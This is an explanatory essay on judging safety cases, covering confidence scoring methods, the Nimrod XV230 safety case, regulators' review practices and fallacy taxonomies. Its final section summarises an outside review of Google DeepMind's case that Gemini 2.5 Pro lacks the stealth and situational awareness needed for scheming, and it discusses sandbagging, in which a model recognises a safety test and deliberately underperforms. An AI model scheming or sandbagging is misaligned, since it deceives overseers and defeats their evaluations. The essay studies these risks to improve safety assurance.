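Under another method, confidence in a hazard log depended partly on whether different people had written and checked it and whether there was information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log written by one engineer and checked by another, both with a long record of incompetence. That record counts as information on their competence, so the log can still receive very high confidence.

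The evidence for these methods was thin, and only two had been assessed empirically. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and their answers typically differed from the method's by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on a five-point scale. The students differed from their own earlier answers by about as much. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to tune the method. The other study didn't measure accuracy, but surveyed the opinions of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the rest were neutral.

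Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They did not claim that the underlying mathematics was wrong, and they accepted that an extreme example can't show how a method performs on typical arguments. But they put the burden of proof on those who propose a method.

### How the defenders of numbers reply

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly reply that their order of work excludes the worst cases. An assessor who knew that a proof was worthless would not accept the claim it supports, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated an average. Contrary operating records would be a defeater, which the team would have to resolve first. They also multiply the average by the confidence in the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete. In Zhao's example, the result is 76.5% when that confidence is 85%, and would be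 0.09% if it were 0.1%.

They call the example of redividing hazards contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally. They add that someone who splits one test campaign into ten should have less confidence in each part. This is a fair answer for test campaigns, but less so for hazards, because two competent teams could easily list different numbers of them.

The reply about order works, but only because of the logical check. The average itself remains insensitive, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. Suppose 20 claims have 95% confidence and one has only 70%, but an assessor has still accepted that one as true. With equal weights, the average is 93.8%. A reader can easily see the weak claim in the 21 separate figures, but not in the combined one.

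Having to give a number can still make people state what they mean. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major failure. They also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk while engineers had serious concerns they had not quantified.

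According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation about prototype software for Assurance 2.0, assessors use probabilistic doubt to find weak parts of an argument, compare arguments and assess residual risks, but not to make overall decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby say in an earlier report that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

### A number for an AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried Assurance 2.0 on a small part of a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. This part claims that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in the claim, an assessor would need 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. Barrett and colleagues thought that very hard to achieve, especially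 for forecasts such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product, and expected a complete safety case to be harder still.

The result also depended heavily on the rule used to combine the figures. The illustrative confidences were 48% for detecting the attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for removing the system. Adding the doubts gave zero confidence in the claim, while multiplying the confidences gave 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that multiplication was exactly right here, because each stage's figure was already conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. An assessor who overlooked that condition could easily choose the wrong rule.

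Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's answers and revise them, to get probabilities for individual premises. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

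The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight objections to the cyber argument would hold. Seven of its answers were between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down. Over ten runs, the answers typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. This consistency is poor evidence of accuracy, because 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, whatever roles they play. Graydon and Holloway pointed out that even a method that always reported medium confidence would be repeatable.

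Engineers have similar reservations about numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, in which 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. The exception had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues still recommend techniques like Assurance 2.0, because producing estimates improves the safety case even when the estimates are not credible. They also suggest using rough estimates to decide which objections to investigate first, based on how likely each is to hold, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to resolve.

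They left open whether removing a defeater should raise confidence or merely restore it. In the press network, the answer seems to depend on whether the assessor had already allowed for the doubt. An assessor who never doubted the description would have 98.9% confidence in the claim, and confirming the description would not change that. An assessor who allowed a 10% chance that the description is wrong would have 90.8% confidence, which would rise to 98.9% once the description was confirmed.

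In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) proposes Certus, a method that replaces exact probabilities with phrases such as "very high belief". Assessors define how belief passes from one claim to the next. They can also include defeaters and make a judgement depend on whether evidence is available or on measurements from a system in use. Diemert tested properties of the method such as stability and sensitivity, and applied it to a case study. The phrases avoid false precision, but assessors can still disagree about what "very high" means, and a rule for combining phrases can hide a weak claim, as averaging numbers can.

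### What an author can act on

None of this evidence shows that arguments with high scores are more likely to be right. To find out, researchers would need a large record of scored arguments and any accidents that followed, but Graydon and Holloway note that accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

SCSC's advice to name the attribute at fault does not depend on such a record. In the 21-hazard example, the author can learn what to fix from the criticism "the proof for hazard 20 used the wrong premises", but not from a belief of 0.765.

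The same is true of the press, even though its network handles dependence correctly. An author told only that confidence is 90.8% might pay for a third line of evidence from the same description instead of checking Issue 3, because the figure doesn't show that both legs depend on it.

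## How the criteria are applied in regulated industries

Regulators rely on people to read a safety case and take responsibility for it, and seldom ask for a single measure of confidence in it. The organisation that owns the system checks the case first, often with an independent assessor, and in many industries a regulator then decides whether the system may operate. These checks fail if the people involved trust one another's word instead of reading the case, as happened with the RAF's Nimrod.

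### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto the hot cross-feed pipes, which carried air between the engines.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000. The case listed a fire around the hot-air duct as hazard H73. But the official inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with H73 in both groups.

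The people who should have caught this had several chances:

1. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work.
2. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.
3. The officer responsible signed off the case without checking it carefully, a failure that the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares with that of hygiene inspectors who missed obvious errors in a butcher's paperwork.
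4. The project team then worked through the open hazards itself and classed H73 as tolerable.

A reviewer with no knowledge of fuel systems would have found the main fault in minutes by checking coverage. A claim that the aircraft's hazards are under control needs support for every hazard, and two in five were still marked unfinished in the hazard records.

A search for counter-evidence would also have helped. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recalled that people had come to treat fuel leaks as normal. In 2004, while the safety case was being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Both were reasons to doubt that a fire near the duct was improbable.

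Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. That record was real evidence, but much of it came from younger aircraft, so its relevance to an ageing fleet was doubtful. The approvals were also dependent, because two of the three organisations that appeared to vouch for the safety case had relied on what the third told them.

BAE said in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". But the safety case was unfinished whatever started the fire. The Nimrod crash is therefore strong evidence that somebody has to read a safety case, and only weaker evidence for the subtler criteria, because opening the hazard log would have been enough to see that the case was unfinished.

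*The Nimrod Review* (2009) led to a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the inquiry also recommended bringing safety cases in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases", which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". These qualities make people more likely to read and understand a case, but do not help them judge whether its argument is right. The name "Risk Case" never caught on.

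### Who reviews a case, and with what power

| Field | Who checks the case | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| UK defence | The project's safety committee, an independent auditor if the project has one, and defence regulators | Regulators can withdraw approval to operate equipment |
| UK military aviation | An independent assessor, then the MAA | The MAA can keep an aircraft off the military register |
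| UK nuclear power | The operator's own independent assessors, then the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | ONR can refuse permission to start a reactor, or order a shutdown |
| Automated driving | The developer and an assessor; in the EU, also an approval authority | The EU authority can refuse approval; the US federal regulator can order a recall |

For UK defence projects, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) distinguishes three kinds of sign-off in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Someone who agrees a report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. Someone who endorses it confirms that it meets policy and good practice, and someone who authorises it accepts responsibility. All of them sign a report summarising the case, because the MOD considers that nobody can approve the body of evidence itself. This is practical for a case with thousands of documents,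 but it allows people to sign without looking at the evidence, as they did with the Nimrod.

The MOD's guidance covers several of the criteria well. On coverage, a case must provide evidence that the system meets every safety requirement and that the requirements themselves are valid. On directness, arguments from "explicit product evidence" are generally more credible than appeals to the development process. On counter-evidence, people should challenge the case throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute" its evidence and arguments. A project that rejects independent advice must justify the rejection in writing. A case may legitimately conclude that the system is not safe enough.

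The guidance is weaker on robustness. It tells people with direct knowledge of the subject to review and agree any assumptions that evidence cannot replace, but not to work out how a false assumption would affect the conclusion. It also has no test for whether lines of support depend on each other. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that omissions are harder to find than faults in what the author has written, and that a diagram can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour".

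The rule for military aircraft is stricter. The 2022 version of the Military Aviation Authority's (MAA) *Air System Safety Cases* requires the person who will be accountable for operating an aircraft to own its safety case before the aircraft enters service. The MAA looks at the case several times as it develops, beginning with the outline business case, when changing the design is still cheap. Assessors must not be "unduly influenced by commercial, peer or rank / status pressures", which can arise when a contractor advises a customer or a junior officer checks a senior one's work.

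The rule treats a system as unsafe until somebody proves it safe, and "sets primacy in challenging all claims, arguments, evidence and evidence owners". For coverage, the case must address every current or intended operation of the aircraft. But the rule has no specific test for dependence, directness or margin, and leaves detailed guidance to a separate manual. The Military Aviation Authority (2025) extends the same general approach to AI, which it says needs evidence that is sufficient in both quantity and type.

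The 2022 changes also reduced outside scrutiny. The Military Aviation Authority's *Transitional Arrangements of the RA 1200 Series* (2022) removed the requirement for yearly independent assurance of aircraft in service. The owner of the case now carries out the yearly check, and must strongly consider another independent check if the aircraft's use changes. Owners of the case know their aircraft best and have to live with the consequences, but the Nimrod's problems built up over decades of service, when the people closest to the aircraft had come to see fuel leaks as normal.

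ONR's principles for assessing nuclear safety cases come closest to covering all the criteria. Operators should show that a case is complete for its purpose, identify where it is optimistic or uncertain, and test how sensitive its conclusions are to assumptions, data and methods. For important safety software, ONR expects evidence of good development and a separate, independent examination of the finished product, the same two argument legs that the Sizewell B case used. Inspectors still have to judge for themselves how much the legs have in common.

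In automated driving, the American standard UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, although the assessor may work for the developer. The standard sets no pass mark for safety, so conforming to it cannot show how much safety margin a vehicle has. Developers in the US can put a car on the road without federal approval of its safety case, whereas EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires an authority to assess the manufacturer's safety evidence first.

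Most of these rules focus far more on whether reviewers are independent of the author than on whether the lines of evidence are independent of one another. An outside assessor under no pressure could still miss that the factory press's fault tree and tests share a source.

### Faults in published safety cases

Few safety cases are public, so researchers know little about how often real ones contain faults. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight public arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on which objections were justified.

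The first case supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, so that more could fly at once. It contained 29 faults, most of them repetitions of one weak inference. A typical claim was that direct evidence showed the training designed for flight crews was valid. Only one of its four premises was about validity, while the others stated that somebody had specified parts of the training. This is a failure of relevance, because training can be specified in detail and still be bad.

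The second case concerned the safety of all European airspace and had 14 faults. Its argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, but it did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. An argument that a system is safe because each of its sub-systems is safe has the same gap in coverage.

The third case, for a Swiss radioactive waste store, had to support a claim about the next ten million years. Both readers found it the most convincing, and they agreed on only two faults. One part of the case called its treatment of uncertainty pessimistic or conservative without giving evidence, so a reader could not tell how robust the conclusion was.

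The first two cases were preliminary, and the readers judged the reasoning rather than the safety of the systems. The study therefore shows that serious organisations publish arguments with gaps, but not how common such gaps are or whether they make accidents more likely.

Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, in eight groups such as circular reasoning and omission of key evidence. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it. The Nimrod handover meetings cast doubt on that assumption.

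Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, made a broader list. They searched twenty years of publications for safety arguments with recorded defeaters and found only ten suitable papers, which yielded six arguments, including their own work on small drones. Two of them sorted the defeaters independently and then settled on seven categories, illustrated here with their drone examples:

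| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Two one-minute flights are the only evidence that the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The tests of maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not check the communications system |
| Structure | One electrical fault at the ground station disables several things, including the transmitter |
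| Adversaries | Somebody jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

Gohar and colleagues do not report how many defeaters fell into each category, so the paper does not show which kinds are most common. Logical fallacies have by far the most subtypes, but this is because Gohar and colleagues took a detailed classification from Greenwell's earlier work.

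The list is useful to a reviewer who has run out of ideas, but it needs care. "Something unforeseen" is too general to be a reason to doubt a particular claim. One example also wrongly treats reliance on a hundred successful flights as the gambler's fallacy. If those flights were representative, they would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%, though that is weak evidence for a drone that must be very safe.

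Neither list has an entry for two lines of support that share a source. Gohar's "structure" category covers parts of a system that fail together, but not arguments that fail together. A reviewer who relied on either list, or on the MOD's guidance, could therefore examine a case thoroughly without testing for dependence.

In *Systematic Evaluation of (Safety) Assurance Cases*, Chowdhury, Wassyng and colleagues (2020) proposed criteria for judging the quality of an assurance case as a whole, and separated the criteria for structure from those for content. Most of the criteria would apply equally well to a case about security or reliability. They tried the criteria on existing cases, but these initial tests did not establish that different reviewers would reach the same verdict.

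### Whether reviewers find the same faults

The best available figures on agreement between readers come from a study by Greenwell and colleagues, although it used two readers to find more faults rather than to compare their judgements.

| Case | Reader A | Reader B | Different faults | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
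| Waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

(The readers later decided that one of A's three objections to the waste store was mistaken.)

Agreement on the first case was even lower than it looks, because 15 of the 29 faults were the same inference repeated. A stopped marking it after a few instances, while B marked every one. Counting that inference once leaves 15 different faults, and the readers had only one in common. Each found two passages with ambiguous or misleading language, but not the same two. A had more experience with logic and found a wider variety of faults.

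Low agreement suggests that two readers are not enough. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same calculation works for faults. In the whole-airspace case it gives:

10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 faults

The readers found 14 faults, so about six would remain if they worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find. In practice, both readers tend to find the more obvious faults, so the true number left is probably higher. But some apparent misses may be differences of opinion about what counts as ambiguous.

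These figures come from two readers and three cases, so they are an illustration and not a measurement of reviewers in general. The readers were also researchers with no special knowledge of air traffic or nuclear waste. Professional assessors might agree more often, but they might also share the same training and miss the same faults. The experiment on confidence scores had a larger sample of 31 master's students, but they did not search for faults.

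### Whether structured criticism finds more

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, tried a structured method on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. They chose it because it matters in many countries and because it relies on indirect evidence, as safety standards typically do. People had already reviewed and revised it several times, so ordinary reading had missed any serious faults that remained.

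They first rewrote the standard in GSN, as an argument that a product conforming to it is adequately secure. Graydon then went through the argument a few steps at a time. At each step, the method required him to look for vague wording, hidden assumptions, known fallacies, missing evidence, and past experience that contradicted the claims. He also had to check whether supposedly independent lines of reasoning relied on the same sub-argument, the test that the MOD's guidance lacks. Finally, he checked each objection against the original text, in case the fault lay in the rewriting.

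Graydon raised 173 issues and discarded 52 of them at the final check. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanation, and 33 were mostly about vague wording. As an example of inadequate evidence, the standard required source code from which the developer could build the product, but not complete evidence that the developer had built it from that code. If the product was built from different code, tests and reviews of the supplied code are not evidence about what customers receive.

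This is impressive for one analyst with no particular expertise in security, working for several weeks. But Graydon and Kelly are clear that it was not a head-to-head comparison. No other analyst spent as long on the same standard without the method, and a careful newcomer might have found many of the same problems. Graydon and Kelly also had no objective measure of how serious an issue was. Because a critic can nearly always ask for more evidence, they asked for it only where the cost would not be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is also a matter of judgement.

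Structured review finds more faults in software than informal reading does. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds for safety arguments, but nobody has yet shown this with a good experiment. Greenwell and colleagues planned one in 2006, in which students and professional engineers would look for faulty arguments with or without a list of fallacies, but their paper contains no results from it. A similar trial today could plant known faults in several safety cases, including some caused by shared sources, and count how many each group found and how many false alarms it raised. Without such a trial, the main reason to use the criteria is that they remind reviewers to ask questions they might otherwise forget.

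### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of a program, has a more basic objection to safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. The Nimrod safety case fits her description closely, because the people who wrote and reviewed it started from the belief that the aircraft was safe.

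Defenders of safety cases reply that a reviewer can be sceptical where the author is not. Rushby and others, in a report quoted by Gohar and colleagues, suggest that a systematic search for defeaters "may be an effective way" to counteract the bias. The MOD's instruction to try to refute a case has the same purpose. Unlike a pile of test reports, an explicit argument also gives a hostile reader something definite to attack.

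The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on the reviewer being truly hostile. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser but did not try to refute anything. A reviewer who hopes for more work from the same customer, or who learns about the system only from its author, may share the author's optimism. Gohar and colleagues warn that the search for defeaters can suffer from confirmation bias, for instance if analysts list only doubts they already know how to answer.

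A reviewer also doesn't remove Leveson's concern about the design stage. The factory may already have built the press by the time somebody tries to refute the finished case, and even an honest author will find it easier to argue that a slow-stopping flywheel is acceptable than to replace it. Her approach can be combined with adversarial review. Engineers can search for ways the press could hurt someone while they design it, and an outsider can later challenge the argument that they found enough of them. The outsider's fee and any future work should not depend on whether the press gets approved.

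## An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review of a Google DeepMind safety case. The six outside reviewers followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

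### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns the use of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, inside the company. The danger it addresses is "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument is roughly this:

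1. Ordinary oversight of employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company.
2. The company will oversee AI models at least as closely, and models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.
3. So a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it could act as covertly as the most skilled humans.
4. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its setting and being able to use them.
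5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did too poorly on tests of stealth and situational awareness to have what it would need.
6. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only needs to show that the model lacks one of them. The case therefore has two argument legs, and in principle the conclusion still holds if one of them fails.

The reviewers found the case unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its possible defeaters. But they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy the model. DeepMind cited the case in the description it published with the model, but its later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory.

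The reviewers chose to judge the safety case as support for a deployment decision. This is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research, because the reviewers criticised it for lacking a hazard log and a numerical risk target, which a research paper does not need. The faults they found in the reasoning matter in either kind of document.

### Harm that needs neither ability

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument beneath it covers only harm through scheming. In the abstract, DeepMind makes the weaker claim that the models are "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm.

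The broad wording was apparently deliberate. Barrett and colleagues thought DeepMind was assuming that its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the top claim needs a separate argument about oversight, because tests of stealth and situational awareness can't show that oversight would work.

Two important terms were also unclear. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide where to draw the line. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind did not explain whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

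The reviewers then made their own list of ways that severe harm could occur and compared it with DeepMind's. Several required neither stealth nor situational awareness. For example, an engineer might let an AI coding assistant change the settings of a system close to live services. The change passes the automatic checks, a colleague approves it without noticing the risk, and it later brings down cloud services that airlines and hospitals rely on. The assistant needs only the ability to write and change code. In another example, staff hand over more and more work to AI until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a problem.

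DeepMind's claim as written covers these accidents, though DeepMind could fairly reply that it didn't mean to argue about them. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the claim to harm through scheming or adding arguments about the other routes to harm. Narrowing the claim is easier, but DeepMind would then need another safety case for accidents.

They also disputed that scheming requires both abilities. A model with little awareness of its situation might receive the information it needs along with its task, and a model with no stealth might do harm openly if people went along with it. They wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities. Future models would find that test much harder to pass, because having either ability would mean failing.

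### Eleven tests of about three abilities

DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers concluded that there were only about three distinct tests.

Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks situational awareness by 2¹¹, or 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8. A reader who began 50% confident that the model lacks it would end at 99.95% in the first case and 89% in the second. The right answer is probably in between, because nine versions of one test protect against a fluke better than a single version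 does.

The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests, the most direct tests of covert behaviour, gave DeepMind's claim much support. A model could fail a third because it was bad at planning rather than at stealth. The reviewers were inconsistent about the other two, treating them as weak evidence for the claim in one appendix and weak evidence against it in another. In one of those two tests, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, which does little to show that they lack the ability.

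The two legs of the argument also depend on each other, because both assume that the model did its best on the tests. If the model recognised a safety test and deliberately did badly, which is known as sandbagging, both sets of results could be worthless. DeepMind acknowledged this doubt about both legs. Barrett and colleagues add that the reasoning is circular, because a model needs some situational awareness to sandbag, and the tests are supposed to show that it has too little.

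The reviewers list the absence of "a proof for lack of sandbagging" as a gap in the case. Nobody could supply such a proof for a model whose inner workings are still poorly understood. They also make a more modest and fairer complaint, that DeepMind applied no technique to reduce the risk and did not work out how much sandbagging would affect the conclusion.

### From the tests to the deployed model

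The reviewers compared likelihoods to judge how strongly the test results supported each claim:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on them | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
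| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them | Moderate |
| It lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence therefore gives moderate support to claims about how the model performed on the tests, but only weak support to the conclusions that matter for deployment. One reason is that a model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested, such as a lack of persistence or skill with software tools. DeepMind also mainly tested the language model by itself, usually in a single session. Inside a company, the model would be part of a larger system with tools, permissions, stored memory and human reviewers. The outside reviewers divided that system into 11 components and found that DeepMind's tests covered only one.

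DeepMind could close some of this gap by testing the whole system, or limit its claim to the language model alone. The second option would make the evidence more direct but the claim less useful, since nobody deploys a language model without the software around it.

The reviewers did not publish numerical likelihood ratios, because the figures would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence thought that doing so had forced them to look at it from different angles, but that the results "were not directly useful".

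### Whether oversight would stop a person

DeepMind set its threshold for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans because it assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labelled its evidence for this assumption "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI models to employees.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, people had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed, without anyone needing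 to be stealthy.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage did meet that threshold, and it contradicts DeepMind's premise as written, because the people who caused it were under ordinary oversight.

However, DeepMind's argument needs only a narrower premise, that oversight stops people who are trying to cause severe harm. Two accidents cannot rebut that premise, but they undercut it somewhat, because an approval process that lets through such a large mistake gives little assurance that it would stop sabotage. But companies also use the threat of prison and other deterrents against saboteurs, which have no effect on honest mistakes. Such deterrents probably wouldn't work on an AI model.

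The reviewers mention a better counterexample only in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion, well above the threshold, after one of its traders, working under ordinary oversight, deliberately hid unauthorised trades. DeepMind could still argue that the trader was unusually good at concealment, or that its own controls are better than the bank's, but it would need evidence for either claim.

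Removing the premise about oversight tests how robust the safety case is. Without that premise, DeepMind has no basis for assuming that a model must be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to be dangerous, so the argument from stealth fails. The argument from situational awareness does not depend on the quality of oversight, so it could still support the conclusion about scheming on its own. The broader top claim, that the model could not cause severe harm of any kind, relies on oversight and would fail.

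The whole argument would then depend on the remaining leg, which has its own problems. DeepMind appealed to "expert consensus" that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, citing two works. Barrett and colleagues checked both and found that they support a link between situational awareness and scheming, but do not establish how much situational awareness a model would need. One of the two also discusses alignment failures that involve no situational awareness.

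The premise is also hard to apply to other companies. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that reuses DeepMind's case in its own argument for using an AI coding agent. While developing this argument, they withdrew the justification about oversight inherited from DeepMind's case. They think such companies would benefit from safety cases written for reuse, which AI developers do not currently provide.

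### Half of the defeaters were DeepMind's own

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters and marked 10 as already noted by DeepMind. DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm, or have a superhuman skill that makes stealth less necessary. It had also accepted that companies have an economic incentive to oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees. It granted that the tests might be too hard or too specific, said to take the human results used for comparison "with a pinch of salt", and called its pass marks "somewhat arbitrary".

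DeepMind considered these doubts important but believed the case would hold for the near future, including for immediate successors of the model within four months. This may have been reasonable in 2025. But DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so under Assurance 2.0 the doubts count as unresolved rather than as accepted residual doubts.

The four-month limit is also not enough on its own. Situational awareness, planning and an understanding of what other people believe all make a model more useful, so developers work to improve them. DeepMind's ordinary work on its models is therefore likely to make the premises of this case false. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would end its validity.

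The review team wrote three counter-cases, which were meant to show only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. The team's findings do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. It is also unclear how much the structured method contributed, because each member first read the case without a set procedure, and many of the later findings already appeared in the combined notes from that reading. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more. The structured review did not further analyse a few important points from the first reading, such as the possibility that a model has only part of an ability.

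All the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 in the previous week, so even the first reading was not a clean comparison. The method clearly helped them organise and explain their objections. But a developer in a hurry might get most of the benefit from several experienced people reading the case separately for a day.

### What older industries would expect

DeepMind's case relies almost entirely on tests of a finished model. In one of the counter-cases, the reviewers argued that established safety-critical industries never accept product testing on its own. They wanted evidence that the version in use is the one DeepMind tested, that its testing software is sound, that its safety staff are competent, and that managers would resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight. Engineers have long had the opposite complaint about other software, that developers offered records of good practice but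 too little evidence about the product.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. But AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the case early enough to influence what goes into the training data or whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

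The papers that introduced safety cases to AI justified them by their record in other industries. The reviewers argue that this record doesn't support what AI developers are doing if they leave out the techniques behind it. Some of the omissions are basic. For example, one published template for an argument about cyberattacks attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it, and the reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's case.

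AI researchers had already answered part of this criticism. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers, explained that they deliberately focused on deployment decisions and that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to the narrower version that AI developers have adopted.

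They are right about timing, since nobody can use a safety case to change a decision developers have already made. But engine designers know from long experience which choices make an engine safer. AI developers know much less about which training choices produce a safe model, so a record of those choices supports a weaker conclusion.

Feakins and colleagues also rely too much on precedent in places. They object to a proposal that developers write a "risk case" alongside the safety case, on the grounds that the UK's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. Neither reason shows that a written opposing argument is useless, and the counter-cases against DeepMind's safety case suggest it can be valuable.

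### What reviewers see and what they may publish

Barrett and colleagues could review DeepMind's case because DeepMind had published it. They spent much of their time reconstructing what it had left out, including the system, its hazards and how serious a failure would be. Had they been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. They recommend that developers let trusted reviewers run tests themselves and read records of the model at work, including failures and near misses. If something must stay confidential, the developer should at least say that it exists and explain its role in the argument.

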